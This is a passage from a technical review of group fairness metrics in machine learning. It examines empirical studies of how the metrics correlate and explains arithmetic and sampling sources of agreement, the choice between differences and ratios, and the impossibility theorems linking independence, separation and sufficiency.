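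Metrics in the same cluster can also give different results. Six clusters have more than one metric, and in 11 of the 42 pairings of these clusters with the seven datasets, some metrics are within their limits and others are not. On Adult, for example, the TPR gap is outside its limits but the FPR gap is within them, so a bank or employer using the model would need to know which error matters more. On Student, the statistical parity difference passes but the disparate impact ratio fails.

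Other disagreements come from applying one limit to different scales. The coefficient of variation is 2 times the square root of the generalized entropy index, so the two have a Spearman correlation of 1. But a model with an entropy index of 0.09 has a coefficient of 0.6, so if the limit is 0.1 for both, the model is fair by the entropy index and very unfair by the coefficient.

At least one reported disagreement must be an error. Both versions of the paper mark German Credit as fair on the TPR gap but unfair on the FNR gap. These gaps always have the same size and opposite signs, and the limits are symmetrical, so the verdicts must match. The journal version also reports a median TPR gap of −0.263 and a median FNR gap of 0.183 for the same models on COMPAS, which is impossible. The preprint's figures, −0.273 and 0.273, are consistent. Several verdicts in the journal version also conflict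 with its own medians. For example, it calls COMPAS fair on the FOR ratio, but the median is below 0.8 for all three training methods. The broad pattern of clusters may well hold after correction, but individual entries are unreliable.

### Insensitive metrics

Majumder and colleagues also looked for metrics that barely respond to changes in the data or training. They computed each metric's interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) over the runs, and called the metric insensitive if this range was usually small compared with the spread of such ranges across all metrics. The generalized entropy, Theil and coefficient-of-variation indices were insensitive in both their overall and between-group forms. The journal version concludes that nobody should criticise a fairness analysis for omitting them.

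The test is biased against metrics with small values. On COMPAS with ordinary logistic regression, the between-group entropy index has a median of 0.003 and an interquartile range of 0.003. The statistical parity difference has a median of −0.281 and an interquartile range of 0.053. Relative to its median, the entropy index varies about five times as much. But a limit of 0.1 is far too wide for the entropy index, so its classification hardly ever changes from fair to unfair. A narrower limit might make it useful.

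### Correlations within each dataset

Computing correlations separately for each dataset avoids the pooling problem. Ma, Ermakova and Fabian (2024) did this for Adult, COMPAS and German Credit in *FairGridSearch*. They trained 930 models on each dataset by combining six learning methods, nine mitigation approaches and five decision thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. They then computed Spearman correlations between eight fairness metrics, taking the absolute value of each metric so that a lower number always meant less disparity.

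The correlations varied substantially between datasets. The statistical parity difference, TPR gap and average odds difference were generally more closely correlated with each other than other metrics were, especially on COMPAS and German Credit. The FOR gap was negatively correlated with the other fairness metrics on Adult and COMPAS, most strongly with the statistical parity difference on Adult. On Adult, models with more equal selection rates tended to have larger gaps between groups in the share of rejected people who were actual positives.

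Ma and colleagues note that this differs from the strong correlations Friedler and colleagues reported, and suggest that different datasets and model settings are the reason. The datasets probably explain little, since all three are also in the Friedler benchmark, although its chart covers only two pairings. A more likely reason is that Ma and colleagues varied the learning method, mitigation and threshold together, while each half of the Friedler chart kept the algorithm fixed. Ma and colleagues also took absolute values, which can reverse a correlation.

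*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) reports a more favourable result, with positive correlations among all its fairness metrics, and infers that existing mitigation methods are insensitive to the choice of metric. But it computed the Pearson correlations over all its datasets, so they may partly reflect differences between datasets. Even a consistently positive correlation can be too weak for one metric to predict another.

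### An index of disagreement in face recognition

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, proposes measuring the conflict between metrics directly with a Fairness Disagreement Index. The paper tests it on face verification, where a system compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. A pair counts as a match if its similarity score is above a threshold. The photographs come from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset with no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names. These are the paper's representative results at one threshold:

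| Group | First letters | Accuracy | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

To compute the index, Alsayed first rescales each metric so that its lowest value across the groups is 0 and its highest is 1. For each pair of metrics, Alsayed then calculates the average difference between their rescaled values and the average difference between the ranks they give the groups. The index is the equally weighted mean of these two numbers, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 when the metrics fully agree and has no fixed maximum.

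With FaceNet, a standard face recognition model, the index fell from 1.14 to 1.10 as the threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.28. With another model, ArcFace, it ranged from 1.05 to 0.99. Alsayed interprets values above 1 as substantial disagreement.

But the index can be high even when the metrics agree. In the table above, group A does best and group D worst on all three metrics. Accuracy has to be reversed before comparing ranks, because high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. The paper does not mention doing this. For the table above, the formula gives about 0.91 without the reversal and 0.02 with it. The reported values around 1 may therefore mostly reflect the direction of one metric.

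The threshold sweep provides better evidence of conflict, because it tracks the gap between the best and worst group on each metric. As the threshold rises, the system accepts fewer pairs, and the disparity in FPR shrinks while the disparity in FNR grows. A system could therefore appear fair or unfair depending on the threshold and the metric. However, the paper also describes the FNR disparity as low and stable across thresholds, and elsewhere as approaching 1. A disparity near 1 would mean that the system rejects nearly all matching pairs in one group and hardly any in another, which would be very odd for groups defined by initials. Since nobody expects initials to affect recognition, the study also provides little evidence about how metrics behave when a real demographic disparity exists.

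### Different estimates of one criterion

Metrics can also disagree because they are poor estimates of the same thing. In yes-or-no classification, an analyst can calculate a TPR gap by counting. Regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as an insurance cost, has no confusion matrix, so the analyst has to estimate how whole distributions differ between groups.

In *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024) tested whether such estimates agree. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets and scored them with four estimators of independence and two of separation. The tasks were to predict law students' grades, communities' violent crime rates and patients' insurance costs. The table gives Spearman correlations between estimators across the 22 models.

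| Estimators compared | Law School | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence: sorting predictions into many classes, and comparing cumulative distributions | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Independence: sorting predictions into many classes, and density ratios | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Separation: density ratios, and a correlation-based estimator | 0.86 | 0.64 | −0.17 |

The two estimators in the first row nearly always agree on which models are fairer. The two in the last row show no such agreement on the Insurance data, where their correlation is −0.17. With only 22 models, that is indistinguishable from zero, so they seem to be unrelated there rather than opposed.

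A density ratio compares how common a given prediction is in the two groups. Researchers often estimate it by training a classifier to guess a person's group from the prediction. In the follow-up *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) changed only this classifier. Ordinary, ridge and lasso logistic regression gave similar results, with Spearman correlations between 0.87 and 1.00 for all three families of criteria. Results differed more between kernel versions of logistic regression, which can fit curved relations. The correlations between the Gaussian and polynomial kernel versions for independence were 0.10 on Law School, −0.58 on Crime and −0.67 on Insurance, and those for sufficiency were −0.66, −0.42 and −0.70. Four of these six values are significantly negative, so on some datasets, the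 models that one version ranks as fairest tend to be those the other ranks as least fair.

Almajed and colleagues also generated 40 synthetic datasets and found that the inconsistency grew with the difference between the groups. One likely cause is that when the groups differ greatly, the classifier becomes almost certain of each person's group, with probabilities above 0.999, which makes the estimated ratio extreme. The method is therefore least reliable for the largest disparities. A weak correlation between independence and separation in a regression study also may not be evidence about the criteria, unless the researchers have first checked that different estimators of each criterion agree.

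### Language models that make decisions

Language models now make or support many of the decisions that fairness researchers study, and recent papers often evaluate them on several group metrics. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) uses equalized odds and equal opportunity. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), which studies decisions made by several models together, adds a gap in accuracy. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses statistical parity and equal opportunity to assess housing placement predictions, and *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports statistical parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity.

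None of these papers appears to measure how the standard metrics correlate across language models. Anyone who does so will again have to separate correlations that follow from the metrics' definitions from empirical findings. For example, *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* defines the equalized odds difference as the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. Whenever the TPR gap is larger, this equals the equal opportunity difference, which is enough to make the two metrics correlate.

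The closest studies correlate other kinds of measures. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) compares language models as judges and finds that models with more biases tend to make more consistent decisions and have lower prediction errors overall. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) examines recommendation systems built on language models and concludes that no existing measure of fairness between individuals is a reliable substitute for group measures.

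*FairLens* (2026) used hiring decisions to test models that process both images and text, and it gives a clear example of two metrics ranking such models in opposite orders. Qwen3-VL gave adverse labels to 0.3% of women and 1.4% of men, and Qwen2.5-VL to 0.8% of women and 3.5% of men. The gap between men's and women's rates is smaller for Qwen3-VL (1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7), but the ratio between them is smaller for Qwen2.5-VL (4.2, compared with 4.8). Adverse labels are rare here, so a small gap can occur with a large ratio, and *FairLens* reports both.

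### The studies compared

The studies differ most in what varies from row to row in their data, and this limits what each correlation can show.

| Study | What varies | Metrics | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedler and colleagues | Splits and tuning of one algorithm at a time | Selection-rate, error-rate and calibration measures | 2 pairings of dataset and algorithm | Two main groups of measures |
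| Miron and colleagues | Groups and learning methods | 13 rates within groups, including 4 pairs of complements | 4 | Two or three clusters; patterns agree across datasets at 0.07 to 0.91 |
| Majumder and colleagues | Splits, training methods and datasets | 26 | 7 | Seven clusters, with conflicting verdicts inside them in 11 of 42 cases |
| Ma and colleagues | 930 models per dataset | 8 | 3 | Correlations vary by dataset; FOR gap negatively correlated with the others on two |
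| Alsayed | Groups and thresholds | Accuracy, FPR and FNR | 1 | Index of 0.99 to 1.14, possibly inflated by the direction of accuracy |
| Almajed and colleagues, 2024 | 22 models per dataset | 6 estimators of two criteria | 3 | Spearman correlations from −0.17 to 0.99 |
| Almajed and colleagues, 2025 | 22 models per dataset | Density-ratio estimators of three criteria | 3 | Spearman correlations from −0.70 to 1.00 when only the classifier changes |

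## Why many metrics move together

Majumder and colleagues found that statistical parity clustered with the error-rate metrics, while predictive parity did not. Much of this pattern comes from arithmetic that holds for every classifier and dataset.

### The parts of a selection-rate gap

A classifier selects actual positives at the group's TPR and actual negatives at its FPR. A share p of the group are positives and the rest are negatives, so the law of total probability gives:

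selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

For group A in the running example, this is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.45.

To compare groups a and b, write this equation for each group and subtract b's from a's. Then add and subtract p_a × TPR_b + (1 − p_a) × FPR_b, and collect the terms:

selection-rate gap = p_a × (TPR_a − TPR_b) + (1 − p_a) × (FPR_a − FPR_b) + (p_a − p_b) × (TPR_b − FPR_b)

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) proves this equation for yes-or-no decisions. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a version for whole score distributions, which therefore holds at every threshold. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) derives the special case where both groups have the same error rates, so only the last part of the equation remains.

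The three parts are the TPR term, the FPR term and the base-rate term. The next table shows them for the running example, ProPublica's COMPAS counts, and Garg and colleagues' made-up loan example, which has 60 orange and 40 blue applicants.

| Groups a and b | TPR term | FPR term | Base-rate term | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Black and white defendants (COMPAS) | 0.102 | 0.104 | 0.035 | 0.240 |
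| Orange and blue loan applicants | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.300 |

Groups A and B have equal error rates, so their whole gap comes from the base-rate term, (0.50 − 0.30) × (0.70 − 0.20). For COMPAS, about 85% of the gap comes from differences in error rates. Swapping a and b changes the weights and shifts a little of the gap between terms, but its total size stays the same.

The base-rate term grows with accuracy. TPR minus FPR is 0 for a classifier that selects at random and 1 for a perfect one, so a perfect classifier would double the base-rate term for groups A and B to 0.20.

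The equation is also useful for checking published figures. Garg and colleagues' text gives FPRs of 0.2 for the orange group and 0.4 for the blue group. With those rates the three terms add up to 0.13, but the selection rates, 0.60 and 0.30, differ by 0.30. Their table of counts shows that the two FPRs are swapped in the text.

### Statistical parity and average odds

When p_a is 0.5, the TPR and FPR terms have equal weights, and their sum is the average odds difference. The statistical parity difference is then the average odds difference plus the base-rate term. In the five made-up models from earlier, the base-rate term is 0.09 in model 1 and 0.10 in the other four. Because this term is nearly constant, the two metrics have a Pearson correlation of 0.9996 across those models.

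The strength of the correlation depends on how much the base-rate term and the average odds difference each vary. If they vary independently, the correlation is 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the standard deviation of the base-rate term divided by that of the average odds difference. Suppose the base rates differ by 0.20 and TPR_b − FPR_b has a standard deviation of 0.05 across models, which gives the base-rate term a standard deviation of 0.01. If the average odds difference has a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation is 0.98. If mitigation has brought every model close to equalized odds, reducing that standard deviation to 0.01, the correlation is 0.71. A correlation measured on ordinary models can therefore overstate the correlation among mitigated ones.

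At other base rates, the weights are unequal. If only 10% of group a are actual positives, a TPR gap of 0.20 adds 0.02 to the selection-rate gap, about as much as an FPR gap of 0.022. Statistical parity then mostly follows the FPR gap and may be only weakly related to equal opportunity. This may be one reason Ma and colleagues found a closer link between statistical parity and the TPR gap on COMPAS, where nearly half the people reoffended, than on Adult, where about a quarter have high incomes.

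The equation alone doesn't guarantee any correlation, because the TPR and FPR terms can cancel. Rivas and Frank prove that equal selection rates are compatible with any TPR gap from −1 to 1. The gap is 1, for example, when both groups have a base rate of 0.5 and the classifier is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. It then selects half of each group. If the groups instead have equal base rates and equal FPRs, the selection-rate gap is p times the TPR gap. Real classifiers are usually closer to this case, because a group's TPR and FPR tend to rise and fall together.

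### What a lower threshold does

Many group fairness metrics move together because they depend on the same threshold. Once a classifier's scores are fixed, only the threshold is left to choose (Sameni, 2025, *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*). The TPR and FPR are the shares of positives and negatives who score above it, so lowering it never reduces either rate, or the selection rate. If the threshold falls for one group only, that group's three rates rise together, so the signed gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR all move in the same direction. A model that gives one group generally higher scores has the same effect, even with a single threshold for everyone.

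PPV usually moves the other way. Sameni writes it as

PPV = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (FPR/TPR))

so it falls whenever the FPR grows by a larger percentage than the TPR. The five made-up models show this, since they could all be the same classifier with an ever lower threshold for group B:

| Model | Selected from B | Newly selected | Positives among the newly selected | PPV in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
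| 1 | 185 | – | – | 0.81 |
| 2 | 250 | 65 | 46% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 350 | 100 | 30% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 400 | 50 | 30% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 450 | 50 | 30% | 0.53 |

At each step, the newly selected people include a smaller share of positives than those already selected, which pulls the PPV down.

When scores are calibrated, lowering the selection threshold either lowers the positive predictive value (PPV) or leaves it unchanged. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that the PPV of calibrated scores equals the average score of the people selected, and a lower threshold adds only people with lower scores. Without calibration, lowering the threshold can raise the PPV. For example, if five of the ten highest scorers are actual positives and eight of the next ten are, selecting all twenty instead of the top ten raises the PPV from 0.50 to 0.65.

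Even with the same threshold for both groups, calibrated scores do not ensure predictive parity, as Garg and colleagues show with a second loan example. Each group has 100 applicants with scores of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The orange group has 20 applicants at 0.5 and 40 at 0.75, and the blue group has 40 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.75. A threshold of 0.49 selects 60 applicants from each group, so statistical parity holds, but the PPV is 0.67 for the orange group and 0.58 for the blue group. Raising the threshold to 0.55 makes both PPVs 0.75, but the classifier then selects 40 orange applicants and 20 blue applicants.

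Equalising FPRs and equalising PPVs often require opposite changes to the thresholds. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues against equal FPRs as a measure of fairness, notes that they require a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate. For PPVs, *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* finds that the group with generally higher scores may need the lower threshold. In its tests on COMPAS data, equalising PPVs led to a more permissive rule for white defendants, which the paper describes as a problem with the approach.

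*Fairness in machine learning* states its claim too broadly by presenting it as true in any context. Suppose that half of group A are positives and the group's scores are perfect, always 0 or 1, while everyone in group B scores 0.3 and 30% of them are positives. Both sets of scores are calibrated. A shared threshold of 0.25 gives an FPR of 0 in A and 1 in B, so B needs a higher threshold to match A's FPR, despite its lower base rate. The claim does describe cases like COMPAS well, where the scores are about equally informative for both groups.

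Sometimes no ordinary threshold can equalise the PPVs. With calibrated scores, the lowest PPV a threshold can give is the base rate, which results from selecting everyone, so group A's PPV cannot fall below 0.50. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) shows that the best rule for reaching a lower target selects the people *below* a cut-off, who are the least likely to be positives.

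The threshold also helps explain the negative correlations that Ma and colleagues found for the FOR gap, the difference between groups in the share of rejected people who are actual positives. In model 1, the FOR is 0.27 in group A and 0.18 in group B. By model 5, the lower threshold has made the selection rates equal, but it also means that fewer of B's positives are rejected. This lowers B's FOR to 0.11 and widens the gap from 0.09 to 0.16.

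### Three sources of correlation

Gaps in complementary rates, such as the TPR and FNR, have a correlation of −1 by definition, so this correlation is not evidence about the classifiers or data.

**Shared terms.** Two metrics can also contain some of the same quantities without being equivalent. The selection-rate gap contains the TPR and FPR gaps, with weights that depend on the base rate. PPV is linked to the other rates through an identity that Garg and colleagues use to compare metrics:

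PPV × selection rate = TPR × p

Both sides give the share of the group who are true positives. Dividing group B's equation by group A's shows that the PPV ratio equals the base rate ratio times the TPR ratio, divided by the disparate impact ratio. In the running example, this is 0.60 × 1 / 0.78 = 0.77. If the TPR ratio stays the same, raising B's relative selection rate therefore lowers its relative PPV.

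*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) uses information theory to describe the shared terms and measures each gap in bits. The statistical parity gap is how much the decision about a person reveals about their group. The equalized odds gap is how much the decision reveals about their group to someone who already knows the true outcome. The predictive parity gap is how much the true outcome reveals about their group to someone who already knows the decision, and it covers errors among both selected and rejected people.

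Hamman and Dutta then split these gaps into nonnegative components. Statistical parity and equalized odds share one component, the information about the group that is in the decision but not in the outcome. Equalized odds and predictive parity share another, the information about the group that only the decision and outcome together provide. Statistical parity and predictive parity share none. The component found only in the statistical parity gap and the one found only in the predictive parity gap add up to the information that the outcome carries about the group. This total is constant, so when one component shrinks, the other has to grow.

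On Adult, with sex as the group, the constant is 0.037 bits. Hamman and Dutta trained neural networks with seven combinations of fairness penalties and published the components for each. Calculated from these figures, the statistical parity gap has a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the equalized odds gap and −0.94 with the predictive parity gap. The signs are as expected, but the sizes mean little because three of the seven networks have the same values as a classifier that gives everyone the same label, and a fourth is far from the rest.

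**Shared sampling noise.** Metrics computed on the same test set are affected by the same sampling noise. Suppose a test set contains 20 people from group B, six of whom are actual positives, and the classifier selects four of the six and three others. If a different random split replaces one selected positive with a rejected positive, the selection rate falls from 0.35 to 0.30 and the TPR from 0.67 to 0.50. The between-group gaps in both metrics move in the same direction, although the classifier is the same.

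This effect can create sizeable correlations on its own. Imagine two groups with a base rate of 0.50 and a classifier with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.20 in each. There are no true gaps on any metric. But random test sets will show gaps by chance, and standard large-sample formulas give these approximate correlations across test sets:

| Signed gaps | Correlation from sampling alone |
|---|---|
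| Statistical parity difference and average odds difference | 0.86 |
| Statistical parity difference and TPR gap | 0.65 |
| Statistical parity difference and FPR gap | 0.57 |
| TPR gap and FPR gap | 0 |
| Statistical parity difference and PPV gap | 0 |

Noise alone therefore makes statistical parity correlate with the error-rate metrics but not with predictive parity, a pattern similar to the published clusters. The TPR and FPR gaps are uncorrelated because TPR is calculated from actual positives and FPR from actual negatives. The PPV gap is uncorrelated with the statistical parity difference because selecting more people by chance does not change the expected share of positives among those selected.

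A larger test set makes the chance gaps smaller, so that real differences between models can outweigh them, but it does not reduce these correlations. With 100 people per group, the standard deviation is about 0.07 for the statistical parity difference and about 0.09 for the TPR gap, close to the usual tolerance of 0.1. With 10,000 per group, these fall to 0.007 and 0.009. Researchers can remove the shared noise by computing each metric on a different half of the test set, though this makes the estimates noisier.

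The TPR gap is noisier than the selection-rate gap because it depends only on actual positives, who may be few. Rivas and Frank trained a logistic regression on three random splits of Adult, each with 9,045 test records. The selection-rate gap between men and women averaged 19.0 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the TPR gap averaged 12.2 points with a standard deviation of 4.8. The splits also changed the training data, so not all of this variation is noise from the test set. But when the TPR gap varies this much, a few splits cannot give a reliable correlation.

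### Differences, ratios and absolute values

All of these relations are between signed differences. Replacing differences with ratios can weaken them, even when the underlying rates are the same.

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, asked five teams that had published fairness papers why they used differences rather than ratios. All five answered that earlier work had done so. Yet a model that satisfies a difference constraint can badly fail the ratio version. If the FPR is 0.02 for black defendants and 0.01 for white defendants, the difference is only 0.01, but innocent black defendants are twice as likely as innocent white defendants to be labelled high-risk.

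Yeh and colleagues measure how far a ratio falls short of equality by subtracting the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger from 1. This shortfall equals the difference between the rates divided by the larger rate. Since no rate exceeds 1, the shortfall is at least as large as the difference, so a model whose shortfall is within some tolerance also has a difference within it. But common practice uses different tolerances, allowing a difference of up to 0.1 and a ratio as low as 0.8, which is a shortfall of 0.2. Under these limits, meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other. For example, selection rates of 0.80 and 0.66 have an acceptable ratio of 0.83 but an unacceptable difference of 0.14.

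How closely differences and ratios correlate depends on the range of the rates. If all rates are between 0.3 and 0.7, a difference of 0.05 corresponds to a ratio between 0.86 and 0.93. If they are between 0.01 and 0.41, the same difference can correspond to any ratio from 0.17 to 0.88. Yeh and colleagues generated 1.5 million logistic regression models with random weights and tested them on COMPAS and on LIAR, a dataset of political statements labelled true or false. Accuracy stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, and its differences and ratios, plotted against each other, lay almost on a line. FPRs and FNRs ranged from 0 to 1, and their differences and ratios were spread over a wide area.

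Random weights produce many models that nobody would use, so the team also trained models for fairness. Penalising the difference or the ratio gave nearly the same line. The results differed with a Seldonian algorithm, which trains a model to stay within a fairness limit with high confidence. On COMPAS, models with a limit on the difference in FNR had widely varying ratios, while those with a limit on the ratio stayed close to a line. Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) also favours ratios, on the grounds that differences understate disparities when rates are low.

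The case for ratios is weaker than this suggests, because a ratio depends on which of two complementary rates the analyst chooses. FNRs of 0.02 and 0.01 have a ratio of 0.50, but the corresponding TPRs, 0.98 and 0.99, have a ratio of 0.99. The difference is 0.01 either way. Converting to ratios breaks even the perfect correlation between the TPR and FNR gaps. Ratios of small rates are also unstable, and *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) cites an earlier warning against using them when one rate is very small. With 500 actual negatives in each group, FPRs of 0.02 and 0.01 mean ten false positives and five, so a few people could halve or double the ratio. Reporting both differences and ratios, as Yeh and colleagues also suggest, is safer.

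Taking absolute values can reverse a correlation, as it did among the five made-up models, and the base-rate term determines which models are affected. If this term stays at 0.10, as in the running example, the absolute statistical parity and average odds differences have a correlation of −1 among models whose signed average odds difference (A minus B) is between −0.10 and 0. The correlation is 1 among models that are all above or all below this interval. The interval is as wide as the base-rate term, so it widens as the base rates diverge or the classifier becomes more accurate. A study of models with large gaps in the same direction can therefore find that the absolute metrics agree almost perfectly, while a study of well-mitigated models on the same data finds that they conflict.

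## The impossibility theorems and why correlation does not contradict them

The base-rate term that weakens some correlations also prevents any informative classifier from satisfying both statistical parity and equalized odds when two groups have different base rates. Similar theorems cover the other pairs of criteria, and they apply to human judgment as well as to algorithms. Two metrics can still be strongly correlated, because a correlation describes how they change from model to model, while the theorems limit which pairs of values a model can have.

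### Predictive parity and equal error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why COMPAS could not have equalised both Northpointe's measure and ProPublica's. The result is a rearrangement of the formula for PPV given earlier. Among the people selected, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV, and it also equals (1 − p) × FPR divided by p × TPR. Solving for the FPR gives

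FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, the first factor differs, so their FPRs must differ too. Matsui Smola and Smola add an exception for classifiers with no false positives or no true positives. For example, a classifier that selects half of the actual positives in each group and none of the actual negatives has a TPR of 0.50, an FPR of 0 and a PPV of 1 in both groups, whatever the base rates.

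In ProPublica's counts, the first factor is 1.63 times as large for black defendants as for white defendants. The second is 0.85 times as large because the PPV is slightly higher for black defendants. The third, the TPR, is 1.38 times as large. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.91, the ratio of the FPR for black defendants (0.448) to the FPR for white defendants (0.235). The difference in base rates therefore accounts for much of the disparity, but not all of it.

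Chouldechova calls the differences in error rates a "direct consequence" of predictive parity and unequal base rates. Those two conditions do imply that some difference exists, but they don't determine its size or which error rates differ. With equal PPVs, the equation would also allow equal FPRs if COMPAS had flagged only 32% of the black defendants who reoffended, compared with 52% of the white defendants who did, although few people would want such a tool.

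Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly satisfies predictive parity at ProPublica's threshold and at all higher ones, but that its error rates remain clearly unequal even when only scores above 7 count as high risk, as some of ProPublica's critics preferred. She also showed how the gap in false positive rates (FPR) could affect sentences. If everyone marked high risk receives the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average difference in penalty between black and white defendants who do not reoffend is the FPR gap times the range of penalties. With a gap of 0.21 and a range of ten months, the difference is about two months.

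### Calibrated scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, actual positives have the same average score in both groups, and actual negatives do too. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

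The proof needs only one equation. Let y be the average score of actual positives and x that of actual negatives, both the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

This equation describes a line for each base rate, and all these lines pass through x = 0, y = 1. Two different lines cross only once, so groups with different base rates can have the same averages only if every actual negative scores 0 and every actual positive scores 1. For example, if actual positives average 0.70 in both groups A and B, actual negatives have to average 0.30 in A and 0.13 in B.

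Equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions but do not guarantee it. Giving everyone the shared base rate as their score always meets them, but such a score is useless for telling people apart. A more informative score may still favour one group. The other exception is rare in practice because it requires that people with identical recorded features always have the same outcome.

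### Any two of the three families

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that every pair among independence, separation and sufficiency conflicts when base rates differ. Their proofs for scores are short.

**Independence and separation.** At any threshold, independence makes the selection-rate gap 0, and separation makes the TPR and FPR gaps 0. Only the base-rate term remains, so (p_a − p_b) × (TPR_b − FPR_b) must also be 0. If the base rates differ, the TPR must equal the FPR at every threshold, so the score carries no information about the outcome.

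**Independence and sufficiency.** Let f(s) be the share of people with score s whose outcome is positive. A group's base rate is the average of f over its members. Sufficiency makes f the same in both groups, and independence gives both groups the same distribution of scores. Together they make the base rates equal, so no score can satisfy both criteria when base rates differ, not even a perfect or a useless one.

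**Separation and sufficiency.** The average of f in each group is again the group's base rate. Separation makes the average of f among actual positives the same in both groups, and likewise among actual negatives. These averages therefore satisfy the equation from the last proof. Its only solution is f = 1 for every actual positive and f = 0 for every actual negative, so the score predicts everyone's outcome with certainty.

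Unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, this last result does not require the score to be a probability, so it applies directly to COMPAS scores from 1 to 10. But it requires the groups to have the same distribution of scores within each outcome, which is a stronger condition than the equal averages that Kleinberg and colleagues require.

Yes-or-no classifiers face the same conflicts if they have to satisfy the full criteria, which for sufficiency means an equal PPV and an equal false omission rate (FOR). Toolkits often report only one rate from each family, however, and a useful classifier can equalise many such pairs:

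| Pair of families | Full criteria, with unequal base rates | A weaker pair that is possible in groups A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only if selection is unrelated to the outcome | Selection rate 0.45 and TPR 0.70 in both; FPR 0.20 in A and 0.34 in B |
| Independence and sufficiency | Impossible | Selection rate 0.45 and PPV 0.60 in both; TPR 0.54 in A and 0.90 in B |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only if the decisions reveal every outcome | TPR 0.70 and PPV 0.78 in both; FPR 0.20 in A and 0.09 in B |

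*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the first row with an imaginary bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. In both groups, the bank preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. This satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds, but so would choosing 30% of each group at random. Bargh and colleagues advise checking base rates before relying on statistical parity. That is sensible but often difficult, because people tend to choose statistical parity when they lack reliable outcome data, which they would also need to measure base rates.

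*The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017) replaces statistical parity with equal harshness, where harshness is the selection rate divided by the base rate. COMPAS marked 58.8% of black defendants as high risk, and 51.4% of black defendants reoffended, a ratio of 1.14. For white defendants the figures were 34.8% and 39.3%, a ratio of 0.88. Miconi proves that equal harshness, equal error rates and equal predictive values are mutually exclusive when base rates differ, and names perfect and trivial classifiers as the only exceptions. This list omits the classifier above with a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, which is neither perfect nor trivial but has equal error rates and equal harshness. The proof excludes it by assuming that false positives and false negatives both occur.

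### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

Confusing the two kinds of theorem can make a conflict look broader than it is. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the score to be calibrated, but require equal error rates only for the decisions based on it. Both conditions can hold at once, even with a single cutoff for both groups.

The running example allows this. Suppose everyone the classifier selects gets a score equal to their group's PPV, and everyone else gets a score equal to their group's FOR. The scores are then 0.78 and 0.27 in group A, and 0.60 and 0.14 in group B. They are calibrated within groups, and a cutoff of 0.50 reproduces the original decisions, with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this works whenever the cutoff is above both groups' FORs and below both groups' PPVs. When applied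 to COMPAS, their method removed the disparities in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

The theorems still hold. Actual positives have an average score of 0.63 in A and 0.46 in B, so the score fails Kleinberg and colleagues' condition that these averages be equal. The decisions also fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova's equation implies they must. The example refutes only the broader claim that a calibrated score must lead to unequal error rates.

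### How large the violations must be

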